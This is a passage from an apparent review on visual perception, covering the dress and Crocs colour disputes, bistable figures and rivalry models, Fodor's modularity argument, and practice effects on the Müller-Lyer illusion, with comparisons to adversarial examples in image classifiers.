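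It is much harder to establish where these assumptions come from. Wallisch proposed that they reflect the light people have lived in. Early risers ("larks") get more bluish daylight and late risers ("owls") more yellowish artificial light, so larks should discount blue and see white and gold more often. His surveys supported this, with the share who saw white and gold rising steadily from strong owls to strong larks. Owls were also more likely to think the dress was under artificial light. Whether people thought the dress was in shadow mattered more than when they slept. The share who saw white and gold varied with belief in a shadow by about 20% in the first survey and 40% in the second.

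These samples are large, but people answered from memory on unknown screens, and many followed a link at the end of an article about why the dress interests vision scientists, so some may have read the theory first. Feitosa-Santana and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests*, found no link between sleep habits and what 52 observers saw (p = 0.898). A study that small could easily miss a modest effect, so sleep habits may still matter a little, but they are a poor predictor of what a given person sees.

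Witzel and colleagues doubt that lasting differences between people are needed to explain the disagreement over the dress. They think viewers interpret this particular scene spontaneously, then stick to that interpretation because the photograph looks like a record of a real place. On that view, the same person might assume shade in one picture and lamplight in the next.

### The Crocs and the socks

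Wallisch wrote in 2017 that the field's failure to make another image like the dress suggested that nobody fully understood the effect. Two years later, he and Karlovich tried to make one in *Disagreeing about Crocs and socks* (2019). They chose Crocs, plastic shoes sold in 28 colours, because recognising the shoe does not reveal its colour. They put a pink pair with white socks on a black background and lit them with green light, adjusted until the shoes reflected roughly grey light.

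An example with invented numbers shows how assumptions about lighting change the colour people see. A pink shoe reflects 90% of red light, 60% of green and 70% of blue. Under a greenish light with 60 units of red, 90 of green and 77 of blue, the shoe sends about 54 units of each to the eye, which is grey. A white sock that reflects 90% of all three sends 54, 81 and 69, which is pale green. A viewer who assumes the sock is white can infer that the light is green and the shoe is pink, but a viewer who thinks the sock itself might be green has no reason to correct for the light and sees a grey shoe.

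Wallisch and Karlovich kept data from 5,762 online participants. Under ordinary white light, about 98% correctly named the colour of each of two pairs of shoes, one pink and one mint green, so bad screens and careless answers can't explain much of the later disagreement. Under coloured light, all five test pictures divided people. The most evenly divided picture showed the pink shoes, which 40% called green, while grey, pink and beige were each chosen by more than 10%. The mint pair divided people less, with 61% and 69% agreeing on beige or orange in its two pictures.

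People who saw the socks as white were over 12 times as likely to see pink shoes as people who did not. This may only show that people are consistent within one picture, because seeing white socks and seeing pink shoes both result from discounting green light. Whether people wear white tube socks is a better test because it concerns their experience outside the picture. Those who wore them did see pink more often, but Wallisch and Karlovich admit that the effect was too weak to claim that they understood this part well. They also had no version in which the socks gave no clue to the lighting, and they retouched some of the pictures slightly on a computer.

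Every picture Wallisch and Karlovich built with their recipe split viewers, whereas only a handful of the trillion or so photographs people take each year are known to do so. The recipe was less useful for predicting what each person would see. People's answers about the Crocs predicted how they saw another viral photograph, of a trainer that looks pink and white to some and grey and green to others. Nearly 90% of those who saw pink Crocs saw a pink trainer, against just over 10% of those who saw green Crocs. But the answers hardly predicted how people saw the dress. If a general habit of discounting coloured light explained both images, answers about one would have predicted answers about the other. Wallisch and Karlovich suggest that how people see the Crocs depends on their assumptions about fabric, while how they see the dress depends on their assumptions about daylight.

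### How much remains unexplained

In Witzel and colleagues' data, the assumed light is associated with 15% of the variation in perceived dress colour with everyone included, and 52% without the outliers (the squared correlations). Even without them, about half the variation is unexplained, although some of that must be error in people's colour settings.

The reasons people assume different lighting are even less clear. Wallisch cites a twin study that attributed about a third of the variation to genes. In his data, the share seeing white and gold also varies with age, rising from about half in late adolescence to just over 60% in middle age, then falling to about 30% by 75. He lists yellowing of the eye's lens, different lighting in people's youth and retirement from bright office screens as possible causes, but says his data can't separate them. Pigment in the retina may also contribute.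 Rabin, Houser and colleagues (2016), in *Blue-Black or White-Gold?*, measured macular pigment, a yellow pigment that absorbs blue light, in 39 people. Those with more of it were more likely to see white and gold, but Wallisch considers the effect too small to explain the full range of reports. *What colour are your eyes?*, a published lecture on the genetics of colour vision, concludes that no theory yet explains why the answers fall into two kinds.

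### Which viewers are mistaken

Viewers who see blue and black are right about the real dress, while those who see blue and brown are closest to the colors of the pixels. White and gold matches neither, but a white and gold dress in the shade would have produced the same pixels, so the pixels of the dress alone can't rule it out. The rest of the photograph doesn't settle the question either because, as Wallisch points out, the upper part suggests daylight and the lower part artificial light.

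Seeing the dress's colours correctly doesn't show that someone reasoned better. When Toscani and colleagues altered the photograph, the added clues about its surroundings mainly changed the answers of white-and-gold viewers. Viewers who correctly saw blue and black may therefore have been making less use of the available evidence. According to a recorded University of Oxford lecture, people can also disagree about the real dress when it hangs in slightly ambiguous light, so the camera was not the only cause of the disagreement.

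This makes the dress a poor match for GoogLeNet's avoidable mistake about the panda. If the oracle is someone who has examined the dress, Borji's formula would still count the white-and-gold viewers as fooled but not the blue-and-black viewers, who saw the same pixels and may have made a luckier assumption about the lighting.

A closer counterpart in machine learning is the set of images on which Reznik and colleagues made pairs of robust models disagree. Such an image shows that two systems have different decision boundaries, but not which boundary is badly placed. The Crocs pictures are a human version. Wallisch and Karlovich designed them to divide people who agree almost perfectly about the colour of the same shoes in white light. They could not choose which viewers would see which colour, though. An attacker who wanted a particular person to see grey shoes would first have to find out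 what colour that person assumes the socks are.

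## Ambiguous figures and binocular rivalry

Perception of the dress and the Crocs varies mostly between viewers, but a single person who keeps looking at a multistable figure sees it change back and forth between two or more interpretations, although the picture stays the same.

The classic ambiguous figure is the Necker cube, which the Swiss crystallographer Louis Albert Necker described in 1832. It is a line drawing that shows all twelve edges of a cube, as if the cube were made of wire. Nothing in the drawing indicates which of two overlapping squares is nearer, so the viewer seems to see the cube from above for a while and then from below. Rubin's vase, which the Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin made famous, can be seen as either a vase or two faces in profile with a gap between them. In the duck-rabbit, two long shapes on one side of a drawn head can be seen as either a duck's bill or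 the ears of a rabbit facing the other way.

Binocular rivalry produces a similar alternation by giving each eye a different image. In *The time course of binocular rivalry reveals a fundamental role of noise*, Brascamp, van Ee and colleagues (2006) showed people small patches of stripes, with one eye's stripes at right angles to the other's. Viewers saw one set, then the other. At full contrast, each of the four observers saw one set for an average of about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds at a time.

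### Conflict between the eyes

The Necker cube gives both eyes the same drawing, and a real wire cube in either position would fit it. In rivalry, one eye might see vertical stripes and the other horizontal stripes, which hardly any single object could produce. The visual system therefore has too little evidence with the cube, but conflicting evidence in rivalry. *Perceptual multistability* (Safavi, Rolland and colleagues, 2025) describes a visible consequence of this conflict, which is that people often see a patchwork of both images, and a change can start at one spot and spread like a wave. Nobody has observed this with ambiguous figures, whose interpretations exclude each other.

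Binocular rivalry seems to involve competition both between the eyes and between the images. *Multistability and Perceptual Inference* (Gershman, Vul and Tenenbaum, 2012) discusses two experiments that swapped the images between the eyes. In one, the swap came while the viewer saw only one image, and the viewer immediately saw the other, so the same eye had stayed dominant. In the other, flickering patches were swapped rapidly, and a single percept lasted longer than the interval between swaps, so the same image had stayed dominant. Brain imaging also suggests that both kinds of competition occur.

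Despite these differences, people who switch quickly in rivalry tend to switch quickly with ambiguous figures too.

### How long each percept lasts

Dominance duration, the time that one percept lasts before the next takes over, varies irregularly. Most durations are moderate, very short ones are uncommon, and a few are long. A gamma distribution, which has this skewed shape, usually fits them well. Moreno-Bote, Knill and Pouget (2011), in *Bayesian sampling in visual perception*, found that the standard deviation was about 0.6 times the mean for a display of overlapping stripes. With a mean of 3 seconds, the standard deviation would be 1.8 seconds and the most common duration just under 2 seconds.

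If a switch were equally likely at every moment, the shortest percept durations would be the most common, and the standard deviation of all durations would equal their mean. Measured durations vary less than that relative to their mean, so a percept that has just appeared must be less likely to be replaced than one that has lasted a while.

The Dutch psychologist Willem Levelt published four propositions in the 1960s about how durations depend on the strength of each image, for example its contrast. In their modern form, they are roughly as follows:

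1. Strengthening one image increases the share of time for which people see it.
2. Increasing the difference in strength mainly lengthens the periods in which people see the stronger image.
3. Increasing the difference in strength slows the alternation.
4. Strengthening both images equally usually speeds up the alternation.

*A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* treats the second and fourth of Levelt's propositions on binocular rivalry as the core laws, with the others following from the second. Suppose both percepts last 2 seconds on average, and a change in contrast lengthens the stronger image's duration to 4 seconds but shortens the other's only to 1.8. The stronger image's share of viewing time rises from 50% to 69%, which matches the first proposition. A full cycle takes 5.8 seconds instead of 4, so the percepts alternate more slowly, which matches the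 third.

Levelt's original second proposition stated that changing the contrast of one eye's image affects only how long the other eye's image stays visible. Brascamp and colleagues tested this with sixteen combinations of contrast. It held when the unchanged image had high contrast, but when that image had low contrast, the change mainly affected how long the changed image stayed visible. Both results fit a simpler rule, which became the modern version of the proposition. Under this rule, changing the contrast in either eye mainly affects how long the higher-contrast image stays visible.

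People have limited control over what they see. They can try to hold on to one percept, and extended training on a feature can make it dominate for longer. Safavi and colleagues note that binocular rivalry is harder to control than ambiguous figures are.

### Competition, fatigue and noise

In the traditional explanation, two groups of nerve cells, one for each percept, inhibit each other, so the more active group suppresses the other. That group's activity gradually declines (adaptation), which weakens its inhibition until the other group takes over. On its own, this mechanism would make the percepts alternate at regular intervals.

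Moreno-Bote, Rinzel and Rubin (2007), in *Noise-Induced Alternations in an Attractor Network Model of Perceptual Bistability*, made random fluctuations in nerve activity the main cause of switching. An attractor is a state that a network tends to settle into, and their network had one for each percept. Without noise, it stayed where it was. The 2011 paper gives a simplified version with a single variable $r$, the difference in activity between the two groups. It moves downhill on the curve

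$$E(r) = r^2(r^2 - 2) - g\,r,$$

while noise pushes it about at random. Here $g$ is the strength of any cue that favours percept A. With no cue, the curve has two valleys of equal depth, at $r = 1$ (percept A) and $r = -1$ (percept B), and a hill between them that is 1 unit high. A cue of $g = 0.2$ makes the hill about 1.2 units high as seen from valley A and 0.8 from valley B. The noise then takes longer, on average, to push the system out of A, so A lasts longer.

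Brascamp and colleagues found good evidence for noise in the transitions between percepts. In some conditions, about half the transitions away from one image ended with that image returning. Transitions lasted on the same scale as the periods of dominance. Three existing models based on adaptation and inhibition, run at their original settings, predicted much shorter transitions and too few returns. The study had only four observers, including one of the researchers, but each contributed about 180 dominance durations per eye in each condition.

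Noise alone doesn't work well either, because it makes the durations too irregular. According to the talk abstract *Noise-induced alternations in attractor models of perceptual bistability*, the attractor model needs a precise balance of noise and adaptation to produce realistic durations. *Top-down influences on ambiguous perception* describes work in which the settings that best fitted people's data lay in a small region between the two extremes, where percepts are fairly stable but still respond to changes in the image. In the sketch above, adaptation corresponds to a slow rise in the floor of whichever valley the system occupies.

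### Sampling from two peaks

Gershman and colleagues asked what purpose alternation might serve. The posterior for an ambiguous input has two peaks, one for each interpretation, and computing it exactly is usually too hard. Markov chain Monte Carlo can approximate it by moving at random between neighbouring interpretations, under rules that make it spend more time on the more probable ones. On their account, the visual system uses this kind of sampling, and the percept at any moment is the latest sample.

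Their model of rivalry divides the scene into a grid of small patches. It also estimates whether each eye's signal is reliable at each patch, since something might be blocking that eye's view. The program updates one patch or estimate at a time, choosing the new value at random but favouring values that match the input and the neighbouring patches. If most of a patch's neighbours show the left eye's stripes, the patch will probably show them too. Occasionally, a patch changes anyway, its neighbours change to match, and the change spreads across the grid.

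This explains the skewed durations without adding adaptation. Each patch changes after a random time, and a full switch needs several such changes in sequence. If a switch needed three successive waits with the same average length, the standard deviation would be $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, of the mean, close to the measured 0.6. The gamma curve that Gershman and colleagues fitted to their simulation implies a ratio of about 0.83, so their simulated durations were less regular than those measured for the striped display, though the two displays were different.

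The model also reproduces the travelling waves, the blending of the two images at low contrast, and the reversal of Levelt's second proposition. But these results don't clearly favour it over a neural model, because neighbouring groups of cells that influence each other can also produce spreading changes. Gershman and colleagues call their model a caricature, and they applied it only to rivalry, not to the Necker cube. A more serious weakness, which they also admit, is that a brain that keeps only its latest sample has no record of its uncertainty, so some other brain area would have to collect the samples.

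Moreno-Bote and colleagues devised a sharper test of sampling. If the percept is a sample from the posterior, the share of time an observer sees it should behave like a probability. Suppose that the two interpretations of a Necker cube are equally probable, and then shading is added that is three times as probable if the viewer is looking down on the cube. The odds that the viewer is looking down become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. An observer who samples would see the cube from above 75% of the time, while one who always saw the most probable interpretation would see it from above all the time.

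A second, independent cue of the same strength would make the odds 9 to 1, or 90%. In general, if cues 1 and 2 alone give shares $f_1$ and $f_2$, both together should give

$$f_{12} = \frac{f_1 f_2}{f_1 f_2 + (1-f_1)(1-f_2)}.$$

Seven people watched two overlapping sets of stripes drift in different directions and held down a key to report which set seemed to be behind. The cues were the spacing of the stripes, their speed and, in a second experiment, a difference between the two eyes' images that signals depth. Moreno-Bote and colleagues measured the effect of each cue alone, then used the formula, with no adjustable parameters, to predict the effect of two cues together. These predictions closely matched what people reported, but predictions from a rule that used only the stronger cue, which would give 75% instead of 90% in the example, did not.

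This is the best evidence for sampling, but it doesn't rule out competition between nerve cells. One simulated network switched at random with realistic durations but violated the formula, and the same network followed the formula when its inputs responded linearly. Random alternation therefore isn't enough to show sampling, and a competing network can do the sampling. Reichert, Series and Storkey (2011) argue in *Neuronal Adaptation for Sampling-Based Probabilistic Inference in Perceptual Bistability* that adaptation can even improve sampling. The data rule out models that switch through fatigue alone, but noisy competition and sampling are compatible with the data and with each other.

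The shares also don't have to equal the true probabilities. The formula still holds if the brain squares the odds before sampling, but the shading would then give 90% instead of 75%.

### Are these images on a decision boundary?

Some of the evidence fits the idea that a multistable figure lies on the decision boundary between two interpretations. With neutral cues, the percepts' shares for the striped displays did not differ significantly from one half, although two of the four tests came close to significance (p = 0.06 and 0.051). Alternation is also fastest when both percepts are seen for equal time.

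But an image can alternate between interpretations without being on the boundary. Safavi and colleagues report that people see the Necker cube from above more often than from below. The shaded cube, at 3 to 1, would be even further from the boundary and would still switch. Multistable figures are more accurately described as lying in a band around the boundary, where both interpretations are probable enough to be seen.

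People also differ from classifiers in their certainty. At its decision boundary, a classifier gives two labels the same probability, which engineers would read as doubt. Backus (2009) points out in *The Mixture of Bernoulli Experts* that people can confidently report the appearance of a bistable figure. Someone looking at the Necker cube sees a definite cube, then a different one a few seconds later, rather than a vague compromise.

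A typical classifier also gives the same label every time it receives the same image. An engineer could make it alternate by drawing each label at random from its probabilities, but the draws would be independent, whereas a human percept persists for a while. Alternation therefore depends on how a system turns probabilities into an answer, and doesn't by itself show that the system is easy to attack. Even with random draws, a network that confidently calls an altered panda a gibbon would answer "gibbon" nearly every time.

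An adversarial example starts as an image far from the classifier's decision boundary. If a network gives "bananas" odds of 99 to 1 over "crocodile", an attacker has to shift the logarithm of the odds by about 4.6 to make them even. With 150,528 input values to change, each needs to contribute only about 0.00003. The two interpretations of the Necker cube are already at even odds, and a tiny change to the figure has little effect on what people see. If a faint cue changes the odds by 2%, an observer who samples interpretations according to their probability sees the favoured cube 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, whereas a classifier that always picks the more probable label would go from a tie to the same answer every time.

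### Should ambiguous images count as adversarial?

Wichmann and Geirhos do not count the duck-rabbit and other multistable images as adversarial examples. They also exclude hybrid images, which combine the fine detail of one picture with the coarse shapes of another. Their reason is again generality, since attackers can alter any image, while these pictures are ambiguous by nature.

That argument has the same gap here as it does for illusions, but the formal definition gives a stronger reason not to count ambiguous figures as adversarial examples. It requires a correct answer that the observer gets wrong, and neither "duck" nor "rabbit" is wrong.

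Borji's formula also excludes the case where added lines make an unambiguous drawing ambiguous, because it requires the correct answer to stay the same. A solid cube seen from above shows nine edges. Adding the three hidden ones, each 60 pixels long and 2 wide, turns it into a Necker cube, which viewers will sometimes see from below. Seeing the solid cube from below is a mistake, but the Necker cube fits both views equally well. A lesser problem is the size of the change, which alters 0.7% of the pixels in the 224 by 224 image used earlier and has an L2 norm of about 19, against about 2.2 for a typical attack.

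In one respect, ambiguous figures are closer to adversarial examples than the classic illusions are. A viewer of the duck-rabbit can switch from seeing one kind of animal to seeing another, and the artist chose both animals. Researchers have also used computers to synthesise images that divide human observers. But people design all these pictures to fall between two categories, while the crocodile conjecture is about a photograph that everyone recognised as bananas.

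## Whether knowledge or practice removes an illusion

A viewer can hold on to one interpretation of the Necker cube for a while by trying. Knowing the truth has much less effect on the Müller-Lyer illusion. Someone can measure its two lines, find them equal and still see one as longer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took this as evidence that vision works largely without access to what people believe. If he was right, learning about an illusion can't remove it, though practice still might.

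### The argument from persistence

Fodor (1983), in *Modularity of mind*, thought that perception could be both smart and reflex-like. On his account, the five senses and language each have their own modules, which are fast, automatic systems that draw conclusions from the current stimulus and some built-in assumptions but can't consult the rest of what the person knows. He wrote that the evidence perception can use is "considerably less than the organism may know" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*). The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used a closely related term, cognitive impenetrability, for the idea that beliefs can't change what vision computes.

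The argument from the Müller-Lyer lines has these steps:

1. A viewer who has measured the lines believes that they are equal.
2. The lines still look unequal to that viewer.
3. If vision could use the belief, the lines would look equal, or at least less unequal.
4. So vision doesn't use the belief.
5. Other illusions persist in the same way, so vision is closed to beliefs in general.

Hardly anyone disputes that the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal. McCauley and Henrich (2006) reject Fodor's conclusion in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion*, but they knew of no evidence that learning the truth had weakened the illusion within moments. Learning why the illusion occurs doesn't help either.

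The inference that no belief can change perception because one belief fails to is less secure, and Fodor himself qualified it. He claimed only that perceptual modules are closed to outside beliefs, not that perception as a whole is, and only "in certain respects". The phoneme restoration effect, in which listeners hear a missing speech sound that the rest of the sentence leads them to expect, is a possible counterexample. Fodor suggested that the missing information may come from inside the language module rather than from an outside belief. That may be true, but the claim is harder to test if its defenders can redraw the module's boundaries to fit each counterexample.

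Fodor cared about this because, if scientists' theories shaped what they saw, supporters of rival theories might never agree on what an experiment had shown. He therefore separated observation, which the modules produce, from the beliefs people form by weighing what they see against everything else they know.

### Long training and weak beliefs

The philosopher Paul Churchland (1988) called the modularity thesis almost certainly false, and irrelevant to the dispute about science even if true. He argued that long training may change perception in ways a momentary belief can't, citing musicians, whose training changes what they hear. Fodor's (1988) *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"* rejected this argument. According to McCauley and Henrich, Fodor wanted Churchland to show that learning music theory, rather than just listening to a lot of music, changes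 hearing. On the Müller-Lyer figure itself, Churchland argued only that slow change was possible, and his evidence came from a different illusion and from ambiguous figures.

McCauley and Henrich tried to supply the missing evidence. They distinguish synchronic penetration, in which learning something weakens an illusion within seconds, from diachronic penetration, in which the change takes weeks or more. Either could come from an explicit theory or from wider visual experience. They argue that Fodor has to rule out effects of experience as well as theory, because people learn most things without putting them into words, and a module closed only to conscious beliefs would be a much less interesting discovery. Their evidence was a 1960s survey of seventeen cultures, which found that most adults in some of them hardly saw the illusion.

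Amir and Firestone have since disputed that evidence. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* reports from their review that children blind from birth saw the illusion shortly after surgery gave them sight, which is hard to explain by slow learning.

Even if growing up in different surroundings changes the illusion, belief may have nothing to do with it. *Cognition does not affect perception* (Firestone and Scholl, 2016) discusses experiments in which people had to see one side of an ambiguous border as the shape and the other as its background. They tended to pick the side that formed a familiar outline, such as a woman in a skirt. This preference vanished when the experimenters turned the picture upside down, even though people still knew what the outline was. Repeated exposure to certain contours, rather than knowledge, had changed their vision.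 This distinction allows one to keep the claim that beliefs don't alter sight. It gives less support to Fodor's hopes about science, because two scientists with different visual training might still see the same slide differently.

Supporters of predictive processing offer another explanation of persistence. On this theory, the brain continually predicts its sensory input and revises its interpretation to reduce the errors. Beliefs can reach vision, but a strong, precise signal from the early stages can outweigh them. The psychologist Gary Lupyan has defended a view of this kind. The weighting works like the slow-speed prior. Suppose the visual signal is that one line is 12% longer, with a noise of 1 point, and vision treats the belief that they are equal as a vague hint with a spread of 5 points. The combined estimate is

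$$12 \times \frac{5^2}{5^2 + 1^2} \approx 11.5\%.$$

The belief has had an effect, but a matching experiment would probably miss it. Some vision-language models, which process text and pictures together, also keep giving the illusion answer after a user tells them the truth. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the correct information couldn't reach the system that produced it.

However, a ruler is more precise than the eye. If vision treated the ruler's reading as having a spread of 0.5 points, the same calculation would leave an illusion of only 2.4%. A supporter of predictive processing therefore has to explain why the reading has so little effect. Perhaps a belief about total length only loosely constrains the edges and positions that early vision works with. But unless we can measure the weight of a belief independently, a belief with almost no weight is nearly indistinguishable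 from a closed module. The two accounts' predictions differ most when the picture is poor. If a faint or blurred figure raised the visual noise from 1 point to 5, the vague belief would cut the illusion from 12% to 6%, while a closed module would leave it at 12%.

### Six ways to mistake belief for sight

Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that report effects of beliefs, desires or emotions on what people see. According to these papers, desirable objects look closer, hills look steeper to someone wearing a heavy backpack, and the world looks darker to people who have been thinking about their unethical actions. Firestone and Scholl hold that none of this work shows a real effect of thought on vision. They exclude uncontroversial cases such as closing one's eyes, which changes the input to vision but not the processing. They also exclude the "unconscious inference"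 in lightness illusions, because vision makes those inferences whatever the viewer knows.

They trace the remaining reports to six pitfalls:

- Researchers look for effects where their theory predicts them and not where it rules them out. If guilt made everything look darker, it would also darken a set of grey patches that people used to report what they saw, and the two changes would cancel. An effect that survives this test can't be in the percept. Firestone and Scholl call the mistake the El Greco fallacy, after the painter whose stretched figures led some people to suppose that he saw the world stretched. He would have seen his canvas stretched too.
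- An experiment may measure a judgement instead of a percept. People can conclude that a hill would be hard to climb without seeing it as steeper.
- Participants may guess what the experimenter expects. Someone who receives a heavy backpack just before judging a hill has a strong hint.
- The pictures may differ in simple visual features as well as in meaning. Faces of different races may differ in shading, which could affect how light they look.
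- A belief may change what people attend to, which changes the input much as moving the eyes does.
- The effect may lie in memory. People may recognise moral words sooner because one such word brings others to mind, without seeing them any more clearly.

*Perception, As You Make It* (Vinson, Abney and colleagues, 2017) is a commentary disputing Firestone and Scholl's claim that cognition does not affect perception. The case against their claim is strongest on attention. If attending to the shaft of a Müller-Lyer line makes the line look shorter, knowledge has changed the percept indirectly, and someone who wants to see correctly may not care that the effect was indirect.

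The same pitfalls apply to practice. An observer whose errors shrink over hundreds of trials may have come to see the lines differently, or may only have learned to adjust their answers.

### How far practice shrinks the Müller-Lyer illusion

The American psychologist Charles Judd published the first systematic study of practice in 1902. Meyer (1902) reports in the German review *Literaturbericht* that Judd tested himself and one other person, who knew no psychological theories. Neither received feedback. Dewar (1965), in *Stimulus Determinants of the Müller-Lyer Illusion and its Decrement*, says that the illusion had disappeared for both after nearly 1,000 trials over several days. Early on, both felt that they were ignoring the fins completely, but their settings showed that the fins still affected them. People's descriptions of how they judge a figure are therefore poor evidence of how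 they do it.

Dewar's review covers most of the later work. In 1908, Carl Seashore and colleagues gave people 40 trials a day for 12 to 35 days. The illusion shrank, and it shrank faster when people learned how far off they had been, so feedback helps but isn't necessary. The reduction doesn't last. In work by the psychologist Paul Mountjoy, some of the illusion returned within 48 hours and all of it within six months. Seashore's group retested two people after two years and found that the illusion had fully returned.

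Other experiments found no gain from practice, partly because of how the trials began. Parker (1962), in *Destruction of the Müller-Lyer Illusion as a Function of Procedure and Pretraining*, found evidence that the measuring method may decide whether the illusion declines. In Parker's work with Newbigging, it declined when the adjustable line started out too short, or sometimes too short and sometimes too long. It didn't decline in 96 trials when the line always started too long or exactly equal. If practice changed how the lines look, the result should not depend so heavily on the adjustable line's starting length.

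Judd found that practice carried over to figures with a different angle between the fins, and to figures with longer fins. The mirror-image figure was a harder test. An invented example shows why. Suppose the right-hand line has outward fins and looks 20% too long, and practice reduces the error to 5%. When the experimenter swaps the two sides, three things could happen:

| What the observer learned | Error after the swap |
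| --- | --- |
| Discount lines with outward fins | 5% |
| Something tied to that exact picture | 20% |
| Discount whatever is on the right | 35% |

Accounts of Judd's result differ. Dewar says that the illusion came back at nearly its original strength. *The Effect of Practice on the Reduction of the Muller-Lyer Illusion* reports that it returned at full strength but then shrank faster than before. According to Meyer, the second observer's illusion was larger after the swap, and Judd attributed this to the practice itself. A larger illusion would mean that the observer had learned, at least in part, a bias towards one side. That can't be what everyone learns. In a 1959 experiment by Moed, the illusion shrank substantially even though the figure was rotated 180 degrees on every other trial, which would cancel such a bias.

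### Köhler and Fishback's brain currents

In 1950, Wolfgang Köhler and Julia Fishback argued that the decline had nothing to do with learning. They thought that looking at a figure sends electric currents through the visual part of the brain, and that these gradually raise the resistance of the tissue, an effect they called satiation. In their account, satiation builds up fastest inside the V of each pair of fins and pushes the representation of the V away from that area, which lengthens the apparently short line and shortens the other. As evidence, they reported that merely staring at the figure halved the illusion.

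They also gave three reasons why learning could not be responsible. The illusion shrinks without feedback, it returns when the figure is rotated 180 degrees, and some people overshoot and end up with a reversed illusion. Woodworth and Schlosberg replied in 1954 that people find the task hard and start to inspect the figure more analytically, which requires no feedback. A habit formed with one orientation may interfere with another, and anyone whose average error is zero will make errors in the reverse direction in some trials.

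Moed's alternating figure also counts against satiation, because turning the figure should build up satiation on both sides of each V and leave the illusion unchanged. Animal experiments count against the brain currents. Researchers laid strips of gold foil on monkeys' visual cortex and inserted mica plates into that of cats, which should have diverted or blocked any such currents, but the animals could still make the visual discriminations they had learned beforehand.

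### A changed percept or a changed answer

A 1965 experiment by Mountjoy gives the clearest sign that people change their answers. He told one group correctly which line looks too long, told another the opposite, and told a third nothing. The correctly informed group reached nearly zero illusion in under 25 trials. The misinformed group didn't improve, and the uninformed group fell in between. Being told which line looks too long doesn't immediately make the lines look equal, but it can remove almost all the measured error over repeated trials, probably because people shift their settings in the direction they know is right.

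The psychologist Ross Day also found, in 1962, that the illusion declined over 50 trials when he asked people to make the lines physically equal, but not when he asked them to make the lines look equal. Dewar finds this puzzling, because many other studies asked only how the lines looked and still found a decline. Deliberate correction therefore explains some of the results but probably not all.

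Dewar favoured attention as the explanation for the effect of practice. In five experiments with 456 people, he found that the illusion fell faster over 100 trials when the fins formed a sharp angle or the shaft was faint. He then trained some people on fins 60 degrees apart and others on fins 120 degrees apart. When both groups judged the 120-degree figure, those who had practised on the 60-degree one made smaller errors than those who had practised on the test figure itself. He suggested that sharper fins cause a larger illusion and so force people to learn to attend to the shaft. Even without training, observers in a 1904 experiment saw a much weaker illusion when they concentrated on the shaft than when they took in the whole figure.

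Eye movements also change with practice. Judd photographed his observers' eyes and found that their gaze became more systematic and settled near the ends of the shafts. This can't be the whole explanation for the illusion's decline, because in one study, people who practised judging a raised version of the figure by touch then made smaller errors when they looked at it. When observers had to keep their eyes still, some experiments found no decline and others found the usual decline.

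An attentive observer may really see the lines as closer to equal. But a setting on a sliding scale depends on both how a line looks and how the observer decides to respond, and these experiments had no second measure to separate the two.

### Radiologists

Doctors who read scans spend years judging the size of things against misleading surroundings. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 radiologists, trainee radiologists and reporting radiographers with 107 students. The experts had worked with medical images for 12 years on average. Everyone saw the Ebbinghaus, Ponzo and Müller-Lyer figures and the Shepard tabletops, which are normally two identical four-sided shapes that look different because they point in different directions. In each trial, one target was larger, but the illusion tended to make the other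 look larger. The targets differed by 2% to 18% for the Ebbinghaus and Shepard figures and by 4% to 36% for the other two.

| Figure | Experts correct | Students correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ebbinghaus | 49% | 29% |
| Ponzo | 61% | 52% |
| Müller-Lyer, differences of 28% and 36% | 96% | 87% |

The groups did not differ on the Müller-Lyer figure when the real difference was 20% or less, or on the tabletops at all.

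These scores give a rough estimate of each illusion's size if we assume that people answer wrongly whenever the illusion is larger than the real difference and correctly otherwise. On that assumption, the Ebbinghaus illusion is about 10% for the experts and 14% for the students, and the Ponzo illusion is about 16% and 19%. The experts still see both illusions, but more weakly than the students do.

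Wincza and colleagues guarded against deliberate correction better than the older studies did. They told people to go by their first impression and not to try to see through the figures. Each set also included four trials in which the illusion favoured the right answer, so anyone who always picked the smaller-looking disc would have failed them. Excluding people who got fewer than three of these right removed 15 of 59 experts and 31 of 138 students, a large share of both groups.

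It is much less certain that training caused the difference. Neither years of experience nor the number of images a person read each day predicted the experts' scores. Twelve radiography students did no better than twelve psychology students, which Wincza and colleagues take as a sign that people with unusual eyesight don't choose the profession. A sample of 24 could easily miss such a difference, and the comparison doesn't show who stays in the job. The study didn't train anyone, and Judd had reported large gains from practice in 1902, but the University of Lancashire's *The experts that can outsmart optical illusions* calls the study the first research to show that people can be trained to do better at illusions.

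Wincza and colleagues suggest that experts learn to focus on one area and disregard its surroundings. The tabletops have no separate surroundings to ignore, which would explain why the experts had no advantage with that illusion. Radiologists also get feedback, because they judge the size of a tumour or blood vessel by eye and then measure it with calipers on the screen.

### Practice compared with adversarial training

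Radiologists' routine of guessing and then measuring is the closest thing here to adversarial training, the usual way to make a network robust. Engineers look for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part is an attack. For each training image $x$ with correct label $y$, the program searches for the change $\delta$, within the size limit, that raises the loss $J$ most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The program repeats both steps many times for the whole training set.

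Judd's observers had no correct labels and saw the same few Müller-Lyer figures again and again, even as they improved, whereas adversarial training computes a new attack each time the network's weights change. Dewar's finding that practice on sharp fins helps with blunt ones looks like a small version of training on hard examples, and Moed's result suggests that variety matters for people too. A network keeps its robustness as long as its weights stay fixed, but Seashore's observers had lost their gains two years later.

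Training networks to be robust lowers their accuracy on ordinary photographs. Practice may similarly have made Judd's second observer less accurate on the mirror-image figure. Radiologists might judge size less accurately than other people in scenes where the surroundings are a useful guide to it. Wincza and colleagues included trials in which the surroundings helped, but used them only to decide which participants to exclude.

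## Whether size illusions fool the grasping hand

Judd's observers adjusted a line and the radiologists picked the larger of two shapes, so both studies relied on deliberate answers about what people saw. People also use vision to guide their movements. When someone who sees the disc in an Ebbinghaus figure as too large reaches to pick it up, how wide their fingers open on the way gives a second measure of the illusion. Researchers have argued since 1995 about whether the two measures agree.

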